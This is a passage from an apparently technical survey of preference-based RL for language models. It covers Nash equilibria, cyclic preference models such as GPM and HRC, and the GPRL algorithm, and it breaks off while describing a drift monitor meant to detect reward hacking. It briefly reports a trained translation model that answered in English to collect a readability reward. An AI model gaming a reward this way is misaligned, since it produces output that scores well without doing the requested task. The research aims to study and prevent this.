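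These results assume the learner sees the win rate of every response. A language model's trainer sees results only for the responses it samples, which is closer to bandit feedback. With bandit feedback, Cai and colleagues' rate slows to T^(−1/5), so halving the error takes 32 times as many rounds. The bound also grows with the fifth root of d, which makes it useless for text. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) improves the dependence on T to roughly T^(−1/4), so halving the error takes about 16 times as many rounds.

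| Method | Which policy converges | Rate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights in self-play | Average of past policies | 1/√T | Exact win rates, suitable step size |
| Nash-MD | Last policy, to the regularised equilibrium | 1/(β²T), in KL divergence | Exact win rates, shrinking steps |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Last policy | Constant factor per update after burn-in | Exact win rates, a Nash policy that uses every response |
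| Averaging with optimistic updates | Last policy, which is a running average | (log d)/T | Exact win rates, policies that can be averaged |
| The same with bandit feedback | Last policy | T^(−1/5) | Many samples of each policy |

### The distance to GRPO

None of these theorems covers a neural policy trained with GRPO. They treat the policy as a table, in which an update can change the probability of one response without affecting unrelated ones. In a network, all responses share the same parameters. GRPO also estimates win rates from a small group of samples and clips its updates.

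Its division by the standard deviation also keeps advantages large near the equilibrium, where multiplicative weights would otherwise take smaller steps because the win rates are almost equal. Suppose the policy in the 80% cycle gives A 34% of the time and B and C 33% each. The exact win rates of A, B and C differ from one half by 0, −0.003 and +0.003. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into advantages of 0, −1.2 and +1.2, as large as those far from equilibrium. A shrinking learning rate or a KL penalty could still make training settle, but the published proofs do not establish this.

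### Finding the Nash mixture after training

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, avoid the problem by leaving the network unchanged. For each prompt, their method samples N responses from a base model, compares every pair with a preference model, and uses a linear program to compute the Nash mixture of the responses. It then draws the final answer from that mixture. A second version replaces the linear program with optimistic updates and returns their average. Averaging takes little compute here because the policy is a list of N probabilities.

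On three datasets, both versions substantially outperformed the base model, and on the Reddit summaries they matched the win rate of fine-tuned models. Each user prompt requires N responses and N(N − 1)/2 comparisons. The method also cannot produce a good response that the base model never samples. Its error bound grows with the inverse probability of the base model's rarest response, so the bound is almost uninformative for text.

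### Long tasks

So far each policy has given one complete response for the judge to compare. In a long task, an agent takes many actions, and each one affects the situations it meets later. Swamy and colleagues handle this by comparing entire histories of a fixed length. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with that length, and the best policy may need to remember everything that has happened.

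Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, propose an alternative called the Markov decision contest. It has the states, actions and transition probabilities of an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, but replaces the reward with a preference margin M, which compares one state-action pair with another. For a robot, M might favour whichever pair is better on at least two of position, speed and stability. This rule can produce cycles.

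Let x_π(s, a) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s taking action a over the long run. A policy π is optimal if, for every other policy π′,

Σ x_π(s, a) × x_π′(s′, a′) × M( (s, a), (s′, a′) ) ≥ 0

The sum runs over all pairs of states and actions. In other words, a random moment from the optimal policy's run is at least as good, on average, as one from any other policy's run.

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that an optimal policy never needs memory. It can choose its action from the current state alone, using the same rule at every step, although it may have to randomise. They also show that a linear program can find such a policy efficiently, because the long-run shares x satisfy a small set of linear equations. With 10 states and 4 actions in each, the program has only 51 variables, whereas treating each deterministic policy as a separate option would mean considering about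 a million policies.

For larger problems, they propose an algorithm called Hedged Policy Iteration. After K iterations, its remaining distance from optimality is at most proportional to 1/√K, so halving that distance takes about four times as many iterations. A neural version worked on 13 test problems. The theory assumes a finite number of states and that every fixed policy eventually leads to a single recurring set of those states.

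Conversations fit this framework awkwardly. If the state is the full text so far, the number of states again grows exponentially with length. If the state is a short summary, the margin cannot reflect anything the summary omits, such as whether an agent checked its work before reporting success. The contest is therefore better suited to tasks where people can judge individual moments than to tasks where only the complete result matters.

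### The case for a Nash policy when people disagree

Munos and colleagues argue that a Nash policy reflects divided opinion better than the policy with the highest reward. Their example has three responses and three types of people. Each type firmly prefers one response to another and is indifferent about the other two pairs, and together these preferences form a cycle. When type 1 makes up 31.3% of the population and the others 34.3% each, the Nash policy gives the three responses 34.3%, 34.3% and 31.3% of the time, while a policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry reward always gives the first. If type 1 grows to 35.3%, the Nash policy barely changes, but the reward-maximising policy switches entirely to the second response, though a KL penalty would soften that switch.

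In social choice theory, the Smith set is the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. If three responses form a cycle and all beat a fourth response, D, those three are the Smith set. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that, without exact ties, a Nash policy never produces a response outside the Smith set. They extend the result to other payoffs, including log-odds, and show that the policy always mixes several responses when no single response beats all the others.

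The result requires that P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) add up to 1. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models used in practice do not guarantee this. A judge with position bias also violates the condition, but averaging its verdicts over both orders of the two responses restores it.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how satisfied people would be on average. They assume that each person has their own utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses between two responses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model:

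P(a person prefers y to y′) = σ( s × ( u(y) − u(y′) ) )

A larger s means that choices follow utilities more consistently. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case over all populations. For a Nash policy with unlimited data, it is

(s / 2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

The Nash policy's worst-case distortion is at most 1.08 for s = 1, 2.5 for s = 5 and 5 for s = 10. No method can guarantee less if each person supplies only one comparison. RLHF and DPO have a worst-case distortion of at least about s, roughly twice as high. When the policy must also stay close to a reference model, the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with s, while the Nash policy's guarantee stays the same.

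### Objections from social choice theory

The same analysis shows why even the best guarantee is weak. Suppose 60% of people rate A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other 40% rate A at 0 and B at 1. B has the higher average utility, 0.94 against 0.6. With s = 5, the first group chooses A only 62% of the time and the second almost always chooses B, so B wins 62% of comparisons overall and the Nash policy gives B. With s = 50, the first group almost always chooses A, so A wins about 60% of comparisons and the Nash policy gives A. The outcome is worse when people answer more consistently, because their answers no longer show that the first group cares much less than the second.

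A Nash policy can also ignore a large minority. If 51% of people prefer A to B and 49% prefer B, the policy always gives A. Shi and colleagues prove that, even if Bradley-Terry holds, no smooth payoff based on pairwise preferences can guarantee in general that the equilibrium matches a target distribution reflecting the split in opinion.

Cai and Zheng show that this lack of variety is a disadvantage when a model offers several answers. Suppose a policy produces k responses and wins if the user likes any of them at least as much as a rival's single response. For any k, there are populations in which samples from the Nash policy guarantee a win rate only barely above one half, because they are nearly all the same. In the 51–49 example, four samples from the Nash policy never include the minority's favourite, whereas four samples from an even mixture include a given user's favourite 94% of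 the time.

The best possible guarantee is k / (k + 1), which is 80% for four responses. Cai and Zheng prove that the equilibrium of a different game achieves it, one in which k + 1 players each try to beat the combined responses of all the others. The objection therefore applies to the two-player game more than to equilibria in general.

A guarantee for the whole population does not extend to particular groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives the example of two equally large groups with opposite tastes. Any policy that treats everyone alike achieves an average utility of 1/2, while one that is given each user's group can achieve 1. Many chatbots already have relevant information in a user's settings, instructions and saved history.

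The Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF) algorithm maintains a distribution over responses for each group, and groups can overlap. For each user, it combines the distributions of the groups they belong to, then updates those distributions after the user makes one comparison. With enough data, the policy satisfies the Nash policy's distortion bound within every group at once. Smaller groups require more comparisons in total, roughly 100 times as many for a group that makes up 1% of users as for the full population.

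Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, versus 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning, and GLHF had lower distortion in every group they examined. The test shows the benefit of knowing a user's group, but with only four options, it doesn't show how well the method would work on the vast range of responses a language model can produce.

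## How can a model represent cyclic preferences cheaply?

The General Preference Model (GPM), which supplies the reward in GPRL, can represent cyclic preferences with one pass through the network per response. A judge that compares responses in pairs can also represent cycles, but it needs a pass for every pair. A scalar reward model needs only one pass per response but cannot represent cycles.

### From a score to a vector

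Zhang and colleagues build GPM by adding two small output heads to a language model. One converts the model's final internal state, after processing the prompt and a response, into a vector of 2k numbers whose squares add up to 1. The other uses only the prompt to produce k nonnegative weights, λ₁ to λₖ.

The 2k numbers form k pairs, or blocks. If response y has the pair (a, b) in some block and y′ has (a′, b′), the block contributes a × b′ − b × a′. The preference score is the weighted sum over blocks:

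s(y ≻ y′) = Σ λₗ × ( aₗ × b′ₗ − bₗ × a′ₗ )

The function σ then turns this score into a win probability. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of every term, so P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) add up to 1. There is no position bias to correct because neither response comes first in a prompt. The weights let a block count for more on some prompts than on others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that different blocks may come to reflect helpfulness, correctness or style, although training does not assign them these roles.

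Comparing 16 responses takes 16 passes through the network. With four blocks, the 120 pairs then require 480 block scores, each of which takes a few multiplications. This extra computation is negligible compared with a single pass of a 2-billion-parameter model, which performs billions of multiplications for every token. The drawback is that GPM summarises each response before comparing it with another, so it can't re-examine one response in light of the other.

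### One block is a circle

With a single block, every response lies on a circle because its vector has unit length. The score of y against y′ is the weight times the sine of the anticlockwise angle from y to y′. Each response therefore beats those on the half-circle anticlockwise from it and loses to those on the half-circle clockwise from it.

Place A at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, and let the weight be 1. A's score against B is sin 120° = 0.866, and so are B's against C and C's against A. Each wins about 70% of the time, which makes a cycle. (This uses σ as it stands. In training, Zhang and colleagues first divide the score by 0.1, which would raise the 70% to 99.98%.)

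Responses that all lie within less than a half-circle form no cycles, because each one beats all those after it. Even then, the probabilities need not fit Bradley-Terry. With A, B and C at 0°, 80° and 160°, A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, but A beats C only 58% of the time, whereas Bradley-Terry would require 88%.

GPM becomes the Bradley-Terry model when the responses lie on a straight line instead of a circle. If each response has a pair of the form (r, 1), the block score for two responses is r − r′. These pairs have different lengths, so the unit-length rule excludes them. A one-block GPM can still approximate Bradley-Terry by placing all the responses on a short arc of the circle, which is nearly straight, and using a large weight. The two models are not identical, so Zhang and colleagues' remark that Bradley-Terry is a special case of GPM applies only without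 the normalisation.

A single block cannot represent three responses in an even cycle and a fourth that is better than all of them. Suppose D joins the cycle of A, B and C. Wherever D sits on the circle, its scores against the three add up to zero, so if it beats one of them it must lose to another.

### What more blocks can represent

A second block removes this limitation. A, B and C keep their places on the first circle and share a single point on the second, with half of each one's squared length in each block. D has all its length in the second block, a quarter-turn behind that point, so it scores 0.71 against each of the three and beats each one 67% of the time. A, B and C still form a cycle, with win rates of 61%, because the second block adds nothing to their scores against each other.

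With enough blocks, the format can represent any preferences at all. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any n responses, and any table of scores in which s(y ≻ y′) = −s(y′ ≻ y), there are vectors that reproduce the table exactly. One construction uses a block for each response:

1. In its own block, a response has a = 1. In every other block it has a = 0.
2. In block l, its b is half the score by which response l beats it.

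When responses i and j are compared, only blocks i and j contribute, and each supplies half of s(i ≻ j). Another construction needs only half as many blocks when the number of responses is even, so four are enough for eight responses. Neither construction keeps the vectors at unit length, but larger weights and one spare block, in which all the responses point the same way, can correct this.

The theorem guarantees that suitable vectors exist for a fixed list of responses, but training may not find them. A trained GPM also has to compute vectors for responses it has never seen, and the published versions do so with one to four blocks.

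Zhang and colleagues credit Balduzzi and colleagues with a similar theorem in 2018, in work on evaluating game-playing agents. The block score matches a 2016 model by Chen and Joachims, which gives each player a "blade" vector for attack and a "chest" vector for defence. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, write the score as a difference of two matrix products and extend it to preferences that fit only roughly into a few blocks. Duan, Li and colleagues (2017), in *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity*, added a term for each player's overall strength. These models fit a separate set of numbers to each player's match record, so they can't make predictions about a new player. GPM computes the numbers from text, so it can score responses that a policy has only just produced.

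### How accurate is it?

Zhang and colleagues tested GPM on cycles they built from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses to one prompt where, for example, A was rated higher than B for honesty, B higher than C for truthfulness, and C higher than A for helpfulness. This produced four datasets of 216 to 363 examples. After 50 passes over the training data, GPM predicted every preference correctly. A Bradley-Terry model's accuracy on the four datasets was 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%.

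When preferences among three responses form a cycle, any ranking must get at least one of the three comparisons wrong. If all the comparisons count equally, the best possible score for a Bradley-Terry model is therefore 67%. Three of the four Bradley-Terry results come close to that, though Zhang and colleagues liken the results to random guessing. The test pairs came from the same small datasets as the training pairs, so the experiment confirms that GPM can fit cycles, which the theorem already implied, but gives little evidence about whether it can predict them on new prompts.

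The cycles depend on changing the criterion at each link. In one of the paper's examples, about an arts centre in Mississippi, the four ratings total 14 for A, 13 for B and 17 for C, so a judge who weighted them equally would choose C. C also wins on more criteria than it loses against both A and B.

The more practical test was RewardBench, which checks whether a model prefers the better of two responses. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 preference pairs. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) later repeated the comparison with their own training runs in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. The table gives average accuracy in percent, using the best-scoring vector size for GPM.

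| Base model | Bradley-Terry | GPM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, original | 74.85 | 82.29 | 7.44 |
| 2 billion parameters, repeated | 79.76 | 80.99 | 1.23 |
| 8 billion parameters, original | 90.56 | 91.90 | 1.34 |
| 8 billion parameters, repeated | 90.46 | 91.14 | 0.68 |

The large gain at 2 billion parameters comes mostly from a weak baseline. In the repeat experiment, the Bradley-Terry score rose by almost five points, while GPM with vectors of two numbers barely changed, going from 80.33 to 80.99. The remaining advantage is about as large as the effect of minor design choices. In Zhang and colleagues' ablations at this size, GPM scored between 80.18 and 82.29, depending on the vector length and whether it used the weights and the normalisation.

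RewardBench also compares only two responses at a time, and a scalar model can rank any two responses correctly, so GPM's advantage there cannot come from representing cycles in the test data. The extra numbers may instead make the model easier to fit.

### How common are real cycles?

How useful it is to represent cycles depends on how often they occur. Duan and colleagues counted cycles in several datasets of human choices. The average number of recorded comparisons per pair shows how much data supports each result.

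| Dataset | Items | Comparisons per pair | Share of possible three-way cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, small set | 10 | 2,222 | 0% |
| Election candidates | 16 | 369 | 0.44% |
| Jokes | 100 | 180 | 1.77% |
| Sushi, large set | 100 | 5 | 26.87% |

Cycles are rare where data are plentiful. With only five comparisons per pair, chance can reverse many close results and create false cycles. The last figure is also higher than is possible when every pair has a winner, so ties have probably inflated it. The count treats the two directions of a cycle separately, so the share of triples that form a cycle is about twice the figure shown, or 3.5% for the jokes. On these four datasets, Duan and colleagues' model, which allows for cycles, was at most 0.11 percentage points more accurate than Bradley-Terry.

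Competitive games are different. For professional players of the strategy game StarCraft II, Lee and Chen's best model implies that over 70% of triples are inconsistent with a single ranking, although some of these inconsistencies are milder than cycles. None of these datasets covers responses from a language model. For that case, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under an assumption about how people's rankings vary, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. For example, if three people ranked responses at random, any given three responses would form a cycle 5.6% of the time, and 30 responses would contain at least one cycle more than 43% of the time. Real people agree far more than that, and one cycle among 30 responses may matter little to training.

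Most of the evidence on cyclic preferences in language models concerns their behaviour as judges. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would put a quarter of all triples in a cycle. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a rate of 2% for GPT-4o's labels on one dataset. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and finds that cycles are more frequent with weaker judges. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, finds that they are also more frequent when the candidates are close in quality. Reinforcement learning compares similar responses from a single policy, so it is likely to produce more cycles than these averages suggest.

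Many of those cycles could be mistakes. *ELSPR* (2025) treats them that way and filters them out of the data used to train judges. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that they have a structure worth modelling. They asked seven open-weight language models to compare 50 items in each of four areas: jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They then applied a stricter test than looking for cycles. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, any model with one score per item and independent random noise predicts that A will beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. The language models' choices broke this rule more than chance would explain, even when the wording and order of the question were held fixed.

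Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of several Bradley-Terry models, each with its own ranking. The mixture often predicted unseen pairs better than a single ranking did, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. Human answers to the moral dilemmas also split into distinct rankings. The ranking with the most weight (59%) favored children and pregnant women, while another (26%) favored doctors and executives.

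The factual questions complicate this, because cities have a correct order by population. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in some of its rankings and 41st in the main one. A preference model that reproduced such a judge's choices would also reproduce its mistakes.

The strength of a three-way cycle can hint at its cause. Each person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the cycle's three links, so across a population of such people, the three win probabilities add up to at most 2. A cycle in which every link exceeds 67% therefore can't come only from disagreement between people with consistent rankings. GPM can represent cycles this strong.

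### Adding a scalar back

If most preferences follow a ranking and a minority form cycles, a model should handle both together. Huang and colleagues argue that GPM does this poorly. They prove that one block cannot place a dominant response, such as D in the example, above a cycle. They also claim that for any fixed number of blocks, there is some cycle above which GPM cannot place a dominant response.

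The proof of the broader claim has a gap. It puts the same circle in every block, so a new response's scores against the cycle again add up to zero. But a single block could represent the cycle equally well, leaving a second block free for the dominant response. Such a construction appears earlier in the same proof.

The claim holds for more complicated cycles. Suppose five responses are evenly spaced around the circle in one block and placed at twice those angles in another. Reproducing their exact scores takes both blocks, and a sixth response's scores against the five must then add up to zero. A third block would remove that constraint. The weakness therefore exists for any fixed number of blocks, but adding blocks takes little extra computation.

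Huang and colleagues' alternative, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC) model, starts from another result in game theory. Any table of antisymmetric scores splits into a ranking and a remainder that averages to zero for every response. Suppose A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2 and A beats C by only 1. The average scores, counting a tie with oneself as zero, are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C:

| Pair | Full score | Difference of averages | Remainder |
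|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B against C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C against A | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The remainder is an even cycle, although the original preferences have a clear winner. Both the ranking and the remainder depend on which responses are included in the average.

HRC learns the two parts separately and adds them:

s(y ≻ y′) = r(y) − r(y′) + (GPM score of y against y′)

Each response needs 2k + 1 numbers and only one pass. The GPM part has an upper limit for any given prompt, so a response with a large enough lead in r always wins, whatever the cycle looks like. In practice the model also restricts r to a fixed range, which must be wide enough to allow such a lead.

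Training does not guarantee that the model keeps the ranking and the cyclic preferences in separate parts. The GPM part's vectors should average to zero if it represents only cyclic preferences, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this part may have learned some of the ranking.

In a test on artificial sets of four responses, one response beat the other three, which formed a cycle. Accuracy first rose from 50% to about 75% as the models learned which response was dominant, then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. HRC learned the dominant response sooner than a two-block GPM and ended with higher accuracy. A one-block GPM failed to learn the cycle, which fits the geometry.

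The gains on ordinary preferences were smaller. RewardBench 2 is a harder benchmark in which a model usually has to pick the best of four responses. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the number of values per response in brackets.

| Preference model | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry (1) | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| GPM (2) | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| GPM (4) | 56.40 | 69.69 |
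| HRC (2 + 1) | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| HRC (4 + 1) | 57.12 | 70.67 |

GPM does not beat Bradley-Terry at 8 billion parameters, and at 2 billion its result depends on the vector size. HRC scores highest at both sizes, but its lead at 8 billion is only 0.85 points. In a test of the unit-length rule, removing it from the larger HRC model raised the score from 70.67 to 71.25. Differences this small are weak evidence for any particular design.

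### Introducing the cycles gradually

Huang and colleagues also used HRC to train policies, with a variant of SPPO called Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO). It begins with the ranking and phases in the cycles. In round t, the preference score is

sₜ = (1 + λ/√t) × (scalar part) + (1 − λ/√t) × (cyclic part)

Here λ is a single setting that controls the schedule and is unrelated to GPM's weights. With λ = 1, the first round multiplies the scalar part by 2 and the cyclic part by 0. If training continued indefinitely, both multipliers would approach 1 and the average policy would approach a Nash policy of the full game. The experiments stopped after three rounds, when the multipliers were still 1.58 for the scalar part and 0.42 for the cyclic part.

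The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives its length-adjusted win rates (in percent) on AlpacaEval 2.0 after the third round, with preference models of two sizes.

| Preference model and method | AlpacaEval, 2B | AlpacaEval, 8B | Arena-Hard, 2B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, SPPO | 40.08 | 40.56 | 40.9 | 43.7 |
| GPM, SPPO | 40.25 | 41.14 | 42.1 | 41.2 |
| HRC, SPPO | 43.00 | 40.62 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
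| HRC, DSPPO | 44.75 | 41.90 | 46.8 | 44.7 |

Replacing Bradley-Terry with GPM made little difference on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, it helped with the smaller preference model and hurt with the larger one. HRC with DSPPO has the highest score in every column, though its lead is clear only with the smaller preference model. On MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations, this combination scored 7.86 with the larger preference model, below the untrained policy's 8.07.

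With the larger preference model, reversing the schedule to begin with the cyclic part lowered the AlpacaEval score from 41.90 to 38.66. A constant mixture scored 40.62. The scalar part evidently provides most of the useful signal early in training. The schedule also enlarges the scalar part, which sharpens the win probabilities whether or not the preferences contain cycles. Training on the enlarged scalar part alone for all three rounds would show how much the cyclic part contributes, but Huang and colleagues do not report that run.

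## How does the GPRL algorithm work?

GPRL is GRPO with a different way of computing advantages. GPM compares the responses in each group, and GPRL gives every response a separate advantage in each of GPM's blocks. It then puts the blocks on a common scale before adding the advantages. A monitor measures how far the differences between responses are shifting towards one block. If they shift far enough, a controller changes the blocks' weights and strengthens the KL penalty.

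### One update

For each prompt, Umer and colleagues compute the update as follows:

1. Sample G responses from the current policy.
2. Run each response through a frozen GPM, meaning one that does not change during training. It returns k blocks of two numbers.
3. In each block l, average the response's scores against the rest of the group: ŝₗ(i) = 1/(G − 1) × Σ sₗ(yᵢ, yⱼ), over all j other than i.
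4. Normalise each block separately: Aₗ(i) = (ŝₗ(i) − mean of block l) / (standard deviation of block l).
5. Add up the blocks with weights λₗ: A(i) = Σ λₗ × Aₗ(i).
6. Use A(i) as the advantage of response i in GRPO's clipped objective, with the usual KL penalty.

GPRL differs from ordinary GRPO in the order of steps 4 and 5. Adding up the blocks first and then normalising the total would give GRPO with GPM's average log-odds as the reward.

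Step 3 takes very little computation. A response's score against itself is zero, so its average score against the other responses equals its score against the sum of the group's vectors, divided by G − 1. With eight responses and three blocks, this requires only 24 block scores.

The main experiments use those numbers, with responses of up to 512 tokens and one update per group. Clipping has no effect with a single update, so the KL penalty is the only part of the objective that limits how far the policy moves.

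### What separate normalisation does

Suppose a group has three responses and GPM has two blocks with equal weights. In block 1, response 1 scores 0.6 against response 2 and 0.4 against response 3, for an average of 0.5. The table lists the other averages and the advantages calculated from them.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, block 1 | 0.50 | −0.40 | −0.10 |
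| Average score, block 2 | −0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Raw sum | 0.46 | −0.37 | −0.09 |
| GRPO advantage from the raw sum | 1.33 | −1.07 | −0.26 |
| Block 1, normalised | 1.34 | −1.07 | −0.27 |
| Block 2, normalised | −1.36 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| GPRL advantage | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.07 |

The raw sum strongly favours response 1, while GPRL gives response 3 the highest advantage. But the normalised blocks almost cancel, so all three GPRL advantages are close to zero and the group hardly changes the policy.

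This procedure prevents any block from dominating just because its scores are larger. If block 1 mostly reflected length, block 2 mostly reflected accuracy, and block 1's scores were much larger, training on the raw sum would teach the policy almost nothing about accuracy.

The drawback is that a near-tie counts as much as a clear win. Block scores can range from −1 to 1, so response 1 wins clearly in block 1 and loses narrowly in block 2. After normalisation, the narrow loss slightly outweighs the clear win. A block keeps this influence however small its scores are, unless they are all exactly equal.

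Dividing a block's scores by their standard deviation changes the block's weight. In this group, GPRL multiplies the scores in block 1 by 2.7 and those in block 2 by 34, and the factors would be different in another group. GPM's training fits the total score to people's recorded choices, so it supports the balance between blocks in the raw sum, but it provides no evidence that the blocks should have equal influence in every group.

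Rescaling also enlarges errors. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, with a single reward, GRPO's division by the standard deviation creates a lower bound on the noise in a prompt's gradient, which rises as the reward's variance falls. In the example, the variance in block 2 is about 160 times smaller than in block 1. If GPM's errors were equally large in both blocks, their variance after normalisation would be about 160 times larger in block 2 than in block 1.

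### GDPO and other methods with several rewards

Two earlier papers, which the GPRL paper doesn't cite, used the same normalisation for ordinary rewards. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), or Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, does the same and appeared four months before GPRL.

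Ichihara and colleagues show that rewards with a larger scale have more influence on GRPO's advantage. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the advantage has a correlation of 0.20 with the first and 0.98 with the second. Normalising the rewards separately makes both correlations 0.71.

They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese, with one reward for readability and another for accuracy. In one example, the GRPO-trained model answered in English, which earned a readability score of 0.99. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, the GRPO-trained model's translations beat the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the model trained with separate normalisation.

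Liu and colleagues focus on a different problem. GRPO can give different combinations of rewards the same advantage. Suppose a group has two responses, each rewarded on two pass/fail tests, and one response fails both. Under GRPO, the other response gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one test or both. GDPO normalises each reward separately, so that response gets 0.71 for passing one test and 1.41 for passing both.

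GPRL still loses some information when it adds block scores together. In *BalCapRL*, which trains models to caption images, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove that when GRPO adds rewards before rescaling them, a response's advantage depends on its rewards only through their total. GPRL rescales the scores first, but its advantage is also a total. With equal weights, normalised block scores of 2 and −2 therefore produce the same advantage as two zeros.

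Unlike GPRL, GDPO normalises the summed advantages again across the whole training batch, so that their size doesn't grow with the number of rewards. In GPRL, three blocks that rank the responses identically produce advantages with a standard deviation of 3, while three uncorrelated blocks produce 1.7. Larger advantages make the KL penalty weaker by comparison, so changing the number of blocks also changes how strongly the penalty constrains the policy.

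Evidence on whether separate normalisation helps is mixed. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to call software tools, with rewards for correct calls and correct format. Over five runs, the model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it also got the format right more often with GDPO. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on programming tasks. Average pass rates differed by less than 0.2 percentage points at three model sizes, and GDPO's was 1.6 points higher at the largest.

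Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the order of the steps directly in *DVAO*. They trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics, with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within a length limit. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over five benchmarks.

| Method | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 25.78 | 33.31 |
| Add, then normalise | 38.99 | 46.26 |
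| Normalise, then add | 38.75 | 45.42 |
| Normalise, add, normalise over the batch (GDPO) | 13.41 | 14.69 |
| DVAO | 42.19 | 47.49 |

Normalising before adding, as GPRL does, performed slightly worse than adding first at both sizes. GDPO's models nearly always met the length limit but became less accurate than the untrained models. This conflicts with the report by Liu and colleagues that training sometimes failed without the batch-wise step. How much that step helps evidently depends on details of the training setup.

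Jiang and colleagues' own method, DVAO, rests on the opposite assumption to GPRL's, that a large spread in a reward is a sign of useful information and a small spread is noise. It therefore weights each normalised reward by its standard deviation, which cancels the normalisation and leaves the raw sum divided by the total of the standard deviations. This always ranks the responses in a group in the same order as the raw sum. In the three-response example, DVAO would give response 1 an advantage of 1.14.

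Conflicting rewards cause another problem. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) object that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly and makes them compete within a single update. The near-zero advantages in the example are an extreme case of this competition. They instead train a separate policy for each reward, all within one network, and combine the policies' token scores when generating text. On science questions, this method's overall score was 17.8 points higher than GDPO's with one small model but only 1.3 points higher with another.

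### Setting priorities

Equal influence is undesirable when one objective matters more than the others. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example where nearly every response in a group already has good format, yet GDPO ranks a less correct response above a more correct one because the less correct one scores better on format. The paper's method reduces a reward's weight as that reward's average approaches its maximum. It achieved higher accuracy than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics.

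That remedy wouldn't work for GPRL, because a block's scores come from comparing responses from the same policy. The scores average zero in every group, however good the responses become, so the average can't be used to detect when the policy has little left to learn in a block.

Changing fixed weights does not reliably set priorities either. Liu and colleagues halved the weight on response length, but the share of overlong answers barely changed because meeting the length limit was much easier than solving the mathematics problems. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also produced more overlong answers.

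*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of failed training runs, also recommends making secondary rewards conditional on correctness. None of its four GDPO variants beat a baseline that did this. The account attributes the failures mainly to normalisation, which it says diluted the correctness signal, but one run also ran out of memory, so the failures are weak evidence against GDPO itself. To make other rewards conditional on correctness, a trainer has to know which reward measures it, and GPM's blocks are not labelled by what they measure.

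### The drift monitor

GPRL's monitor is meant to detect reward hacking without an outside judge. At each training step t, it computes every block's share of the variance in the average scores:

αₗ(t) = Var(ŝₗ) / Σ Var(ŝₘ), where the sum runs over all blocks m

The calculation uses the scores from step 3, before normalisation, because afterwards every block has the same variance. Drift is the divergence of the current shares from those at the start of training:

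D(t) = KL( α(t) ‖ α(0) ) = Σ αₗ(t) × log [ αₗ(t) / αₗ(0) ]

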